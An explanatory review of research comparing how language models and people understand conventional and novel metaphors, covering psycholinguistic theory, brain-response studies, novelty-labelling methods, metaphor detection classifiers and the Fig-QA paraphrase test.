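# How language models handle conventional and novel metaphors

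## What makes a metaphor conventional or novel, and how is understanding tested?

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, as if it were another, the source. In "a lawyer is a shark", the lawyer is the target and the shark is the source. Jankowiak (2020), in *Normative Data for Novel Nominal Metaphors, Novel Similes, Literal, and Anomalous Utterances*, gives the figurative meaning of "shark" as someone who unscrupulously exploits others. Some psychologists call the target the "topic", and the source the "vehicle" or "base".

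Most adult speakers of English already know this use of "shark", but they must work out the meaning of "viruses are travellers", a new metaphor from Jankowiak's collection, from what they know of viruses and travellers. Language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of writing, have probably been trained on many examples of the first metaphor and perhaps none of the second. Researchers therefore compare models with people on both kinds of metaphor to find out whether new metaphors reduce a model's accuracy more than a human reader's, whether the model's mistakes come from taking the words literally, and whether larger models make fewer of them. The answers depend a good deal on how researchers decide that a metaphor is new and on what a model or person must do to show understanding.

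### From idioms to new metaphors

A conventional metaphor has an established figurative meaning, and speakers can see how its words contribute to that meaning. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase whose stored meaning ("die") can't be worked out from its words. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) give "to attack an argument" as an example of a conventional metaphor. It describes argument (the target) in terms of war (the source) without mentioning war, and dictionaries list this sense of "attack". Their example of a novel metaphor is "the arrested water", where the reader has to work out what it means for water to be arrested.

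A novel metaphor can become conventional. The psychologists Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), suppose that "roadblock" once meant only a barricade across a road. After enough sentences like "fear is a roadblock to success", the word also came to mean any obstacle to a goal. Some metaphors never become conventional. "An encyclopedia is a silver mine" is easy to follow, but "gold mine" already means a source of something valuable, so "silver mine" is unlikely to acquire the same sense.

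### Familiarity and aptness

An unfamiliar metaphor can still be conventional. Familiarity depends on how often people have met the whole expression, while conventionality, as Bowdle and Gentner use the term, depends mainly on whether repeated figurative use has given the source word a general sense. They mention "ritual is a prison" and "indecision is a whirlpool", which Blasko and Connine used as unfamiliar metaphors in a 1993 experiment. Few readers will have seen either sentence, but "prison" is a stock word for anything that confines, and a reader (or a model) who knows that sense can apply it to ritual. A metaphor can also be familiar without being conventional, as when a line of verse is widely quoted but its source word never acquired a general figurative sense. Wang (2022), in *Normed dataset for novel metaphors, novel similes, literal and anomalous sentences*, observes that researchers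 often use "familiarity" and "conventionality" interchangeably, so a test set of "unfamiliar" metaphors may contain many that are conventional.

Aptness is people's rating of how well a metaphor's source captures something true and important about its target. Both new and old metaphors can be apt or feeble, but the new ones that researchers write tend to get lower ratings. When Bowdle and Gentner asked 32 people to rate their figurative statements for aptness on a ten-point scale, the novel ones averaged 4.18 and the conventional ones 6.54. This difference matters because aptness itself affects how quickly people understand a metaphor. Blasko and Connine found that people reached the figurative meaning of highly apt unfamiliar metaphors as quickly as a literal meaning, while moderately apt ones took longer.

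Bowdle and Gentner partly controlled for aptness by comparing how long people took to understand their five most apt novel statements (mean rating 5.13) and their five least apt conventional ones (5.53). In the form "A is B", people took 3,055 milliseconds for the novel statements and 1,880 for the conventional ones. In the form "A is like B", the times were 2,832 and 2,553. Novelty thus seems to slow readers even when aptness is about equal, though five statements of each kind is limited evidence.

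### The career of metaphor

Bowdle and Gentner explain the greater difficulty of new metaphors with their career-of-metaphor account, in which people understand novel metaphors by comparison and conventional ones mostly by looking up a stored category.

Comparison has two steps. In "Socrates was a midwife", the hearer first matches the relations on each side. A midwife helps a mother produce a child, and Socrates helps a student produce an idea, so the midwife corresponds to Socrates, the mother to the student, and the child to the idea, even though a child hardly resembles an idea. The hearer then carries over other facts about midwifery that are connected to the matched relations. Because the child was growing inside the mother before the midwife came, the hearer infers that the idea was already developing in the student before Socrates helped. The hearer leaves out facts that are not connected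 to the matched relations, such as that midwives and Socrates both breathe air.

A category forms when people repeatedly compare different targets to the same thing. Someone who hears that an obsession is a tumor, and later that doubt is a tumor and that a grudge is one, draws out roughly the same abstract pattern each time. Eventually that pattern becomes a general meaning of "tumor" alongside the literal one. A hearer can then place a new target directly under the general meaning. Bowdle and Gentner expect this to be quicker than comparing the target with the literal concept, because the general meaning contains fewer details and a larger share of them fit the target.

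Glucksberg and Keysar proposed a rival view in 1990, that people treat every metaphor as a statement of category membership. In this view, "my job is a jail" puts the job in the category of unpleasant, confining situations, of which a jail is the typical case. This explanation works well for "jail" but less well for a source with no ready category. "A child is a snowflake" suggests that each child is unique, while "youth is a snowflake" suggests that youth does not last, so a hearer cannot settle on the category before considering the target. The *Metaphor* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the career account as a combination of the mapping and category views.

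Bowdle and Gentner tested the account using grammatical form. A simile ("A is like B") has the form of a comparison, and a metaphor ("A is B") that of a category statement. If people understand novel metaphors by comparison, they should prefer them as similes. Sixteen students rated their preference on a ten-point scale, with higher numbers favouring "A is B". Novel statements averaged 2.81, close to the 2.72 for literal comparisons such as "tape is like glue", and conventional ones averaged 4.35. In a second experiment, with 32 students, novel statements took less time as similes (2,871 milliseconds against 3,245), while conventional ones took less time as metaphors (2,063 against 2,257).

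People who interpret by comparison should tend to mention both halves of the statement, as in "both obsessions and tumors grow inside you". Bowdle and Gentner expected this more often for conventional similes than for conventional metaphors, but the rates were 26 and 22 percent, not a reliable difference. They suggest that people may retrieve the stored category before they finish a comparison, even when the word "like" invites one. That is possible, but they had not predicted it.

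### What people find harder about new metaphors

In Bowdle and Gentner's second experiment, students pressed a key when they had a meaning in mind and then typed it in. Averaged over similes and metaphors, they took 3,058 milliseconds to understand a novel statement and 2,160 for a conventional one. Literal sentences took about 1,950. Fewer than 2 percent of trials were excluded because the answer was missing or took longer than 12 seconds, so the students nearly always arrived at some reading. The choice of materials made this easier, however, because Bowdle and Gentner had kept only statements that at least half of an earlier group interpreted in the same way.

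Recordings of brain activity help show when the extra work happens. For *Comprehending conventional and novel metaphors*, Lai, Curran and Menn (2009) chose 104 words and wrote four sentences ending in each: one literal, one conventional metaphor, one novel metaphor and one anomalous. Because all four end in the same word, differences in the response cannot come from the word itself. They measured the N400, a negative-going wave in the voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is typically larger when the word fits its context badly, as in the classic sentence "He spread the warm bread with socks". They analysed recordings from 24 people, who also rated how much sense each sentence made.

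| Sentence type | Example | Mean response time | Brain response at 320–440 ms | Brain response at 440–560 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Every soldier in the frontline was attacked | 1,377 ms | baseline | baseline |
| Conventional metaphor | Every point in my argument was attacked | 1,487 ms | larger than literal | same as literal |
| Novel metaphor | Every second of our time was attacked | 1,620 ms | larger than literal | larger than literal |
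| Anomalous | Every drop of rain was attacked | 1,615 ms | larger than literal | larger than literal |

Conventional metaphors required a short burst of effort that ended within a fraction of a second. Novel metaphors required longer effort, and the brain response to them did not differ reliably from the response to anomalous sentences in either time window. Participants nevertheless rated novel metaphors as making more sense than anomalous sentences, though less than conventional metaphors. The pattern stayed the same when Lai and colleagues removed the sentences whose last word readers could most easily guess, leaving 368.

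In the experiment's pretest, 38 people rated every sentence for familiarity and ease of interpretation, and the novel metaphors scored lower than the conventional ones on both scales. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of a sentence being hard to interpret. Jankowiak's ratings show how large differences in interpretability can be. On a seven-point scale of meaningfulness, Polish speakers gave literal sentences 5.66, novel metaphors such as "scars are a diary" 3.87, and anomalous sentences 1.80.

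Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Conventionality matters in Chinese metaphor but not simile comprehension*, tried to separate conventionality from familiarity. They showed 23 Chinese speakers conventional metaphors ("history is a long river"), novel metaphors ("work is a chorus"), and the same comparisons written as similes. The novel sentences were much less familiar than the conventional ones in both forms, so if unfamiliarity alone enlarged the N400, novel similes should have shown the effect too. Novel metaphors produced a larger N400 than conventional metaphors, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of simile. Yu and colleagues concluded that people process novel and conventional metaphors by different mechanisms.

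The response times in the same experiment support that conclusion less clearly. People took longer to respond to novel metaphors than to conventional ones (835 versus 654 milliseconds), but the gap was larger for similes (822 versus 531). They also responded faster to conventional similes than to conventional metaphors, the reverse of what Bowdle and Gentner had found in English. There is therefore good support for the claim that novel metaphors take people more time and effort. The explanation that people understand novel metaphors as comparisons and conventional ones as categories is plausible but more open to doubt.

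None of these methods measures accuracy. A slow reader may still be right, and a person who rates "every second of our time was attacked" as making little sense hasn't given a wrong answer. Researchers need a test with right and wrong answers to measure how much accuracy people lose on new metaphors.

### Three ways of labelling novelty

Researchers have to sort metaphors into conventional and novel before they can compare scores on the two kinds. Two of the usual methods start from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which contains 186,673 words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Annotators marked every metaphorically used word in the corpus, 24,762 in all, of which 15,155 are content words (such as nouns and verbs, but not prepositions).

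In 2018, Do Dinh, Wieland and Gurevych had crowdworkers judge the novelty of these content words using best-worst scaling, a procedure Momen and colleagues describe. A worker saw four sentences, each with a metaphorical word, and picked the most novel and the most conventional. Each word appeared in six such comparisons, and the researchers converted the choices into a score from −1 (most conventional) to +1 (most novel). People find it easier to pick extremes out of four than to put an absolute number on novelty, and the scores preserve differences of degree. However, sorting the words into two classes requires choosing a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, only 353 of the 15,155 words, or about 2.3 percent, count as novel.

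A small change in the cutoff can greatly change how many words count as novel. Reimann and Scheffler (2024), in *When is a Metaphor Actually Novel?*, set it at 0.45 and count 536 novel words, roughly 50% more than with the higher cutoff. The arrested water example comes from a sentence in this corpus, "The arrested water shone and danced". The crowd score for "arrested" is 0.417, so it is conventional under either cutoff, while "danced" scores 0.516 and is novel under both. The judgements are also noisy. The two occurrences of "block" in "block by block" have the same meaning, but they score 0.176 and −0.029.

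Reimann and Scheffler instead call a metaphorical word novel if the Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English doesn't list the meaning the word has in its sentence. Two annotators checked 1,160 candidates, agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.73), and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They found 421 novel words. One is "pollution" in a sentence that calls pornography "a different kind of pollution". The dictionary covers dirty air, water and soil, as well as noise and light, but not moral corruption. The word's crowd score was only 0.103. Conversely, "gripped" in "the 'casino atmosphere' that gripped US corporate life" had a crowd score of 0.545, although the dictionary lists a sense of "grip" for having power over someone or something.

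The two definitions usually disagree about which words are novel. Reimann and Scheffler's counts imply that only 139 words are novel on both, about a quarter of the 536 and a third of the 421. A likely reason is that crowdworkers are influenced by how rare a word is. Their novelty scores fall as words become more frequent (the rank correlation with frequency in the corpus's training portion is −0.61), and "pollution" is a common word with a new use. A model may therefore fail on a "novel" word merely because it has seldom seen that word in any sense. Consistent with this, detection systems found a larger share of the dictionary-novel words than of the crowd-novel ones.

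The dictionary method is easier to repeat and check, but it depends on the lexicographers' choices, and many languages lack a good enough dictionary. Reimann and Scheffler looked up only the words that earlier annotations suggested might be novel, and treated the rest of the 15,155 words as conventional.

Psychologists usually avoid the sorting problem by writing the sentences themselves. Lai and colleagues built theirs from known patterns. English speakers routinely talk of argument as war, so "every point in my argument was attacked" is conventional, and replacing argument with time gives the novel version. Writing the sentences lets researchers balance the set, which here has 104 metaphors of each kind, and control for sentence length, grammar and word frequency. However, the sentences are short and often odd, and they lack the surrounding text that would normally help a reader. Momen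 and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write 100 conventional and 100 novel metaphors, but warned that this set is not a benchmark of any kind. The metaphors a model writes on request may be ones that are easy for models to understand.

### The main tasks

In a detection task, a system marks which words in a text are metaphorical. Annotators of the VU Amsterdam corpus compared a word's meaning in context with its more basic meanings in a dictionary. In "this was a brilliant move", "brilliant" counts as metaphorical because it means clever, while its more basic sense concerns bright light. The "in" of "in July" also counts, because its basic sense is spatial. Between 33 and 45 percent of the prepositions in the corpus are metaphorical, depending on the type of text. A system can therefore get much of its detection score from words that ordinary readers wouldn't notice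 as figures of speech, without having to explain what any of them means. Because the annotators' labels are the answer key, researchers have a human score to compare with the system's only if they test a separate group of people on the same sentences.

In a forced-choice paraphrase test, the model or person picks the restatement that best captures a metaphor's meaning from two or more options. For "her promise was a paper umbrella", the options might be "her promise was no help when it mattered" and "her promise was a great comfort". With two options, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50 percent. The wrong options also limit what an error can reveal. Someone who chooses the second restatement has misread the metaphor but has not taken it literally. To count literal readings, the test would need an option about an object made of paper.

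In free explanation tests, the model or person writes down what the metaphor means instead of choosing from options. Human judges, or sometimes another model, assess the answer. Guessing hardly helps, but the score depends on the judges, who must decide how much of the meaning an answer has to contain and what to do when a metaphor supports several good readings, as novel metaphors often do.

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a language model assigns to different texts, without asking it a question. A researcher can attach each of the two restatements to the sentence about the promise and record which version the model gives the higher probability. The method suits small models that follow instructions poorly. However, a text's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, which have nothing to do with the metaphor. A related measure, surprisal, is the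 negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. Momen and colleagues use it to estimate how novel a metaphor is. The nearest equivalent for people is the cloze test, in which they fill in a missing word.

### Novelty drop and excess drop

Whenever a task yields a percentage of correct answers, two subtractions are enough to compare models with people:

- novelty drop = accuracy on conventional items − accuracy on novel items
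- excess drop = the model's novelty drop − the human novelty drop on the same items

In an invented example, a model gets 95 percent of the conventional metaphors right and 85 percent of the novel ones, a novelty drop of 10 points. People get 97 and 93 percent, a drop of 4 points. The excess drop is 10 − 4 = 6 points. A negative value would mean that novelty lowers the model's accuracy less than it lowers people's.

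The 85 percent does not by itself show that the model has particular trouble with novel metaphors. If it had also scored 85 percent on the conventional ones, its novelty drop would be zero, and it would seem somewhat weak at the task in general, perhaps because it misreads the instructions. If people had scored 97 percent on the conventional metaphors and 87 percent on the novel ones, their drop would equal the model's 10 points, leaving no excess. That could easily happen if the novel items were less apt or had two defensible answers, since either fault would make them harder for people too. The human scores therefore have to come from the same items, not from an average on some other test.

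Differences in percentage points can be misleading near the top and bottom of the scale. In the example, people's errors rise from 3 to 7 percent, a little more than double, while the model's triple from 5 to 15 percent. Those ratios are closer than the increases of 4 and 10 points suggest. For a weak model, the difference in points can instead understate the effect of novelty. If a model gets 55 percent of the conventional items right on a test with two options, it is only 5 points above guessing, so a small drop on novel items doesn't show that it handles them well.

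Sample size also matters, because the excess drop combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If each percentage in the example is based on 100 independent answers, the standard error of the excess drop is about 5 points, so an excess of 6 points could well be due to chance. With 1,000 answers for each percentage, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

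## Do models do worse on novel metaphors when both kinds are tested together?

Systems trained to label words as metaphorical or literal miss novel metaphors more often than conventional ones, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points. In tasks that involve interpreting or rating metaphors, the difference is smaller or less certain, and in one study models did better on the novel metaphors.

### Classifiers trained on labelled text

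Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020), in *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, compared several systems trained to detect metaphors using the labels in the VU Amsterdam corpus. One used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which the researchers trained further on some of the labelled sentences and tested on others. They separated conventional from novel metaphors at a series of cutoffs in the crowd novelty scores, and measured the system's recall (the share of metaphorical words it found) above and below each cutoff.

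With a novelty cutoff of 0.2, BERT found just under 60 percent of the 828 more novel words and over 70 percent of the 2,876 more conventional ones, a drop of more than 10 points with a standard error of about 2. This cutoff is generous, since it counts even "arrested" in "the arrested water" as novel. A clearer case, with a score of 0.765, is a warning that party leaders could not expect everybody to "goose-step" in the same direction. But the choice of cutoff hardly matters, because every system had higher recall for the conventional words wherever a reasonable number of words lay on both sides. The one exception was DeepMet, which won a metaphor detection competition in 2020 and did well on words scoring above 0.6. There were only 25 such words, so three or four different answers would have changed the result a lot.

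Neidlein and colleagues suspected that the systems had mainly learned which words tend to be metaphorical. They checked this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the words marked by a system that really are metaphorical). BERT's F1 was 53.5 for words that never occurred in the labelled training sentences, 70.3 for words that occurred there one to ten times, and 86.0 for words that occurred more than a hundred times. Even a lookup rule scored 53.2 on the whole test, compared with 77.5 for BERT. The rule marks a word as metaphorical if it was metaphorical more often than literal in the training sentences, regardless of the sentence it is in now.

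The test's mix of words helps a system that works this way. 125 frequent words, many of them prepositions, make up 27,997 of the 50,175 words in the test. On another selection from the corpus, which left out prepositions and other function words, BERT's F1 was only 69.7.

Memory for single words explains only part of the results. The systems did better on an unseen word if the training sentences contained a synonym or a related form, such as "warm" for "warmth". Systems with stronger language models also did better on unseen words. On the content-word test, the F1 for these words was about 46 for two systems that used the older model ELMo, 53.3 for BERT, and 64.9 for a combination of several DeepMet runs.

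### The same systems with a dictionary label

Some of that drop might come from rare words that crowdworkers give high novelty scores. Reimann and Scheffler could test this by comparing results under the crowd label (with a cutoff of 0.45) and under their own dictionary label. They retrained DeepMet, MelBERT and a system by Djokic and colleagues. MelBERT combines two linguistic tests for metaphor. One compares a word's meaning in context with its basic meaning, and the other checks whether the word clashes with its sentence. They also ran each half of MelBERT alone. Djokic and colleagues designed their system to find novel metaphors, and it can learn to predict novelty scores while learning to detect metaphors. The table gives recall in percent.

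| System | All metaphors | Dictionary-novel (103 words) | Crowd-novel (151 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMet | 74.5 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| MelBERT, complete | 70.0 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| MelBERT, basic-meaning half | 68.6 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| MelBERT, clash half | 67.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Djokic, with novelty scores | 72.5 | 60.2 | 50.0 |
| Djokic, detection only | 72.3 | 62.1 | 50.7 |

Recall was 10 to 15 points lower on dictionary-novel metaphors than on all metaphors, and 15 to 23 points lower on crowd-novel ones. The figures for all metaphors include the novel ones, but these are so few that the drops are understated by less than a point. Switching from the dictionary label to the crowd label roughly doubles the drop for the detection-only version of the Djokic system, but changes it by barely one point for the complete MelBERT.

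The samples are small. DeepMet's 63.1 percent is about 65 words out of 103, with a standard error of nearly 5 points, so its 3.5-point advantage on the dictionary-novel words could be chance. All six rows show the same pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't independent results because they share test words. The drop under the dictionary label is better supported than the difference between the labels.

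Reimann and Scheffler think rare words cause these systems more difficulty than new meanings do, and they attribute part of the difficulty to how the models split words. BERT has a fixed vocabulary and divides any other word into pieces. It splits "millipedes", which a writer had used for vehicles in Manchester, into "mill", "ip", "ede" and "s", and every system missed the metaphor. Every system also missed "wriggling" and "indistinguishable", which BERT splits just as badly. But they all detected "drunkenly", which BERT splits into "drunken" and "ly", in a description of a plane with one set of wings "dipping drunkenly". Four words are too few to establish this explanation.

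MelBERT's clash half found the smallest share of the dictionary-novel words. This is surprising, because a novel metaphor should clash with its sentence more than a conventional one does. Reimann and Scheffler suspect the cause is the implementation, which compares the word with a single summary of the whole sentence and may lose the detail that makes the clash visible. Training on novelty scores did not help either (last two rows of the table).

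### When a conventional metaphor passes for literal

There is good reason to expect models to detect novel metaphors better than conventional ones. *Metaphorical Polysemy Detection* (2022) says that novel metaphors violate the statistical patterns of language. Conventional metaphors follow those patterns, so a model that looks for unusual wording would find nothing unusual in a common phrase like "he attacked my argument". Neidlein and colleagues also remark that people notice unconventional metaphors more easily, though they did not test this.

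A more recent study, *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found misses of this kind. It asked ten models to mark every metaphorical expression in whole film reviews. The corpus contained 94 reviews, in which two of the researchers had marked 2,599 metaphorical expressions by hand for an earlier project. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got the best result after further training on four fifths of the reviews, with a median F1 of 0.79 on the rest.

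Two of the researchers then examined this model's disagreements with the human coders in 19 reviews and assigned one or more reasons to each. They gave 189 reasons for expressions that the model had missed. The most common, given 59 times, was that the metaphor was highly conventional, as in "the very near future", which treats time as space, and "the film contains", which treats a film as a container. Conventionality accounted for just 12 of the 129 reasons for expressions that only the model had marked.

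These are counts of reasons, not error rates, so they don't show that the novelty drop has reversed. Conventional metaphors outnumber creative ones in the corpus by about nine to one, so if the model had missed the same share of each kind, about nine in ten of its misses would still have been conventional. Fuoli and colleagues don't give recall for the two kinds separately, so the direction of the difference is unknown. Not all the misses were stock phrases. The model also missed "about as funny as a root canal", perhaps because the comparison is explicit and people often learn at school that similes are not metaphors.

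Fuoli and colleagues also report that Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find only the conventional metaphors in sentences from the VU Amsterdam corpus and some online news. Its best F1 was 30.4, while classifiers using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored between 77.9 and 79.7. Liang and colleagues attributed the low score to several things, including their prompts and the lack of context around single sentences. Still, the result fits the idea that a model needs training on labelled examples before it marks the "in" of "in July" as a metaphor.

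That idea could reconcile the two sets of findings. The older classifiers learned from tens of thousands of labelled words, and most often saw words with conventional figurative uses. A general model that works from instructions has no such labelled words to draw on and may depend more on what looks figurative. This is only a conjecture, and the GPT-4.1 mini result fits it imperfectly because that model had also trained on labelled reviews. To test it, researchers would need to measure the same model's recall for each kind of metaphor before and after training on labelled examples.

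### Choosing between restatements in Italian

A model can detect a metaphor without working out what it means. Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani (2025), in *Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor*, tested interpretation with 140 metaphors from debates in the Italian parliament. They first asked 121 adults to complete sentences such as "By saying bureaucratic elephant, one means something that … like an elephant". They discarded ungrammatical answers and treated all 2,540 remaining interpretations as correct.

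For each metaphor, the researchers then wrote two wrong answers. One took the metaphor literally, such as saying that a "bureaucratic elephant" has a long trunk. The other reversed the usual interpretation, such as saying that a result described as a "crumb" was very important. The test used likelihood scoring, with the metaphor placed before each of the three answers. A model got an item right if it gave the human interpretation at least as high a probability as each wrong answer. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

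The six models were small by current standards, and none did well. GePpeTto, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 39 percent. LLaMAntino, an Italian adaptation of a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 40 percent. Scores for the four Minerva models, trained from scratch on data that was at least half Italian, rose from 43 percent at 350 million parameters to 47 percent at about 7 billion.

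People also rated, from 1 to 5, how often they heard each expression used with the same meaning. "Demographic explosion" averaged 4.86, while a sentence calling the Italian Republic a mosquito coil for businesses averaged 2.40. Mazzoli and colleagues call this conventionality, although it is closer to familiarity. Accuracy rose with the rating in all six models, but the correlations were not strong, and GePpeTto's was not statistically significant. In the Minerva family, the correlation fell as model size increased, from 0.33 to 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21, so the rating accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in the smallest model's accuracy and 4 percent in the largest model's. With 140 metaphors, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the downward trend is suggestive but uncertain.

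Some of the extra errors on unfamiliar metaphors were literal answers. As familiarity ratings fell, all six models gave the literal answer the highest probability slightly more often (correlations of −0.17 to −0.19). The larger Minerva models chose the opposite meaning less often than the smaller ones. But with the opposite meaning excluded, the three larger models' choices between the human and literal answers did not differ reliably from chance, and LLaMAntino favoured the literal answer.

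These models may not be reading the metaphors literally. A text that mentions an elephant's trunk may be probable simply because people often write about elephants' trunks. Mazzoli and colleagues raise a similar possibility for single-verb metaphors such as income that "evaporates", on which the models did worst. They suggest that training data contain many literal definitions like "by saying sleep, one means to rest". Accuracy was highest where both the verb and its object were figurative, as in "sinks its roots into a deep culture". Several of these expressions are close to idioms, and the training data may have included explanations of them.

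### Sentence probabilities in BERT

In *A howling success or a working sea?*, Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021) collected 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and matched each with a literal sentence and a nonsensical one of the same structure. For example, they matched "I could almost taste victory" with "I can taste ginger in this cake" and "I could almost wash victory". If a model treats a creative metaphor as nonsense, it should give the metaphor and its nonsensical counterpart similar scores.

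BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers therefore hid each word of a sentence in turn, recorded the probability BERT gave the right word, and combined the logarithms of these probabilities into one score. A score closer to zero means a more probable sentence. Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the same sentences were, from 1 to 7.

| Sentence type | Human rating | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
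|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5.45 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Conventional metaphor | 4.86 | −3.62 | −3.46 |
| Creative metaphor | 3.69 | −4.10 | −4.04 |
| Nonsense | 2.70 | −4.96 | −4.93 |

Both versions of BERT ranked the four types in the same order as people did. People's ratings differed reliably between all four. BERT scored creative metaphors reliably higher than nonsense, but its scores for conventional and creative metaphors did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Across all the sentences, the rank correlation between BERT's scores and the human ratings was about 0.5.

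The step from conventional to creative metaphors covers 43 percent of the range from literal to nonsense for people, 25 percent for the smaller BERT and 31 percent for the larger one. By this rough comparison, novelty lowers BERT's scores less than it lowers people's. But a meaningfulness rating and a log probability are different quantities, and neither measures accuracy, so this is not a negative excess drop.

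Pedinotti and colleagues also tested whether BERT's internal representations capture what a metaphor means. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers and revises it layer by layer, using information from the rest of the sentence. For "the flowers nodded in the wind", for example, they chose words related to the figurative meaning ("movement", "wave", "sway") and others related to the literal one ("assent", "head", "greeting"). They counted BERT as correct if the sentence's combined representation was more similar to the figurative set. The best layer of the larger BERT was correct for 63 percent of the metaphors, and the best layer of the smaller one for 61 percent. An older method that gives each word the same representation in every sentence was correct for 47 percent.

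Here the effect of novelty depended on the layer. The larger BERT did up to 10 points better on conventional metaphors in some layers, but the difference disappeared near its best layer. The smaller BERT did better on creative metaphors in most layers. At its best layer, the larger model was right about "laughter is the mind sneezing" and wrong about "lawyers are real sharks". When the researchers looked only at the metaphorical words instead of the whole sentence, both models did better on conventional metaphors in every layer.

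They explain this by proposing that the figurative sense of a conventional metaphor is already part of the word's general representation, so the model only has to select it, while the meaning of a creative metaphor depends on the whole sentence and so becomes available later. The explanation is sensible, but the test set is small and the researchers chose the comparison words by intuition.

### Ratings of familiarity

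In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three OpenAI models rate 687 metaphors, 469 in Italian and 218 in English. The models received nearly the same instructions as human raters had in earlier experiments. Depending on the experiment, those raters had judged how familiar a metaphor was, how easily it called up an image, or how comprehensible it was, meaning here how suitable or natural it sounded.

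GPT-4o, the largest of the three, agreed fairly well with people about which metaphors were more familiar, with rank correlations of 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well in English (0.64) but much worse in Italian (0.20). People had rated comprehensibility for only 48 metaphors, all in English, and the correlations for these ranged from 0.69 to 0.79.

In this task, the models did worse on conventional metaphors. The gap between a model's rating and the human average grew as the human rating rose. This trend was steepest for GPT-3.5 Turbo (a slope of 0.37), weaker for GPT-4o (0.23) and nearly absent for GPT-4o mini (0.06). It was also stronger for familiarity than for comprehensibility. People often gave well-known metaphors the top ratings, as if they were ordinary expressions, while the models rated them lower. Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models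 distinguish more sharply than people do between figurative and literal language.

A simpler explanation is that the models rarely give high ratings. Their error would then grow with the human rating, even if they ranked the metaphors correctly. GPT-4o's ranking does seem useful, since its familiarity ratings for 64 Italian metaphors predicted how quickly people responded almost as well as human ratings did. A model that rates a familiar metaphor too low has not necessarily misunderstood it.

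Agreement also varied with the type of metaphor. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.77 for Italian metaphors about psychological qualities ("parents are shields"), but at 0.60 for those about physical ones ("some singers are nightingales"). In English, the correlations were 0.71 for metaphors of motion ("his thoughts were a pendulum") and 0.56 for metaphors of sound ("her chores were a sad tune"). Each group had about 60 metaphors. The researchers attribute the pattern to the models' lack of sensory experience. If a novel set contains more metaphors about sights and sounds than the conventional set, a model may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to novelty.

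### What the comparisons leave out

Two other differences between conventional and novel metaphors are hard to control for. *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (2023) points out that conventional metaphors such as "life is a journey" are certain to be in a model's training data, so models may interpret them partly from memory. The metaphors that become conventional are also usually the ones people found especially apt. Worse performance on novel metaphors can therefore come from less exposure, less apt metaphors, or difficulty working out new meanings.

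None of the six studies provides human accuracy on conventional and novel items, so none can be used to compute an excess drop. Mazzoli and colleagues come closest, since they would only need to give their three answers to a second group of Italian speakers.

| Study | Task | Direction of the difference | People tested on the same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neidlein and colleagues | Detecting metaphorical words | Worse on novel, by over 10 points for BERT | No, annotators supplied the answer key |
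| Reimann and Scheffler | Detecting metaphorical words | Worse on novel, by 10–15 points (dictionary label) or 15–23 (crowd label) | No, annotators supplied the answer key |
| Fuoli and colleagues | Marking metaphors in whole reviews | Unknown; many misses were highly conventional | No separate group; coders supplied the answer key |
| Mazzoli and colleagues | Likelihood scoring of three restatements | Worse on less familiar metaphors, weakly | People wrote interpretations but did not take the test |
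| Pedinotti and colleagues | Sentence probability | Lower for novel, not significant | Yes, but they gave ratings, not right or wrong answers |
| Pedinotti and colleagues | Similarity to figurative or literal words | Varies with model and layer | No |
| Mangiaterra and colleagues | Rating metaphors | Larger disagreement with people on familiar metaphors | Yes, but ratings have no right answer |

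## How well do models pick the meaning of a newly written metaphor?

In Fig-QA, a test published in 2022, models must choose the correct paraphrase of each of 10,256 figurative sentences that people wrote for the test. People have also taken part of the test, so their accuracy can be compared with that of models, though only on sentences meant to be novel. In 2022, the best language model without special training scored 26 points below people. In 2026, researchers reported that two models did not differ significantly from people when asked which paraphrase was right. One of them scored only 74 percent when the researchers instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the paraphrases.

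### Pairs with opposite meanings

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, collected the sentences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A worker wrote the start of a sentence, two figurative endings that gave it opposite or very different meanings, and a literal paraphrase of each version. One pair looks like this:

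| Figurative sentence | Right paraphrase | Wrong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| The meteor was as bright as New York City | The meteor was very bright | The meteor was not bright at all |
| The meteor was as bright as coal | The meteor was not bright at all | The meteor was very bright |

Both versions have the same two answer options, but the right answer switches. A model that always prefers "very bright" gets one of the two right and scores 50 percent. Liu and colleagues took this format from the Winograd schema, an older test of common sense in which changing a word or two reverses the answer.

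The instructions were to write rare or creative metaphors that would seldom appear in books or online but that people could still understand easily. Workers earned 33 cents a pair and could start from three random words if they ran out of ideas. They produced 13,324 sentences. Three of the researchers checked these by hand and removed the ones that made no sense ("he was resourceful like toilet paper"), were too badly written to follow, or broke the format.

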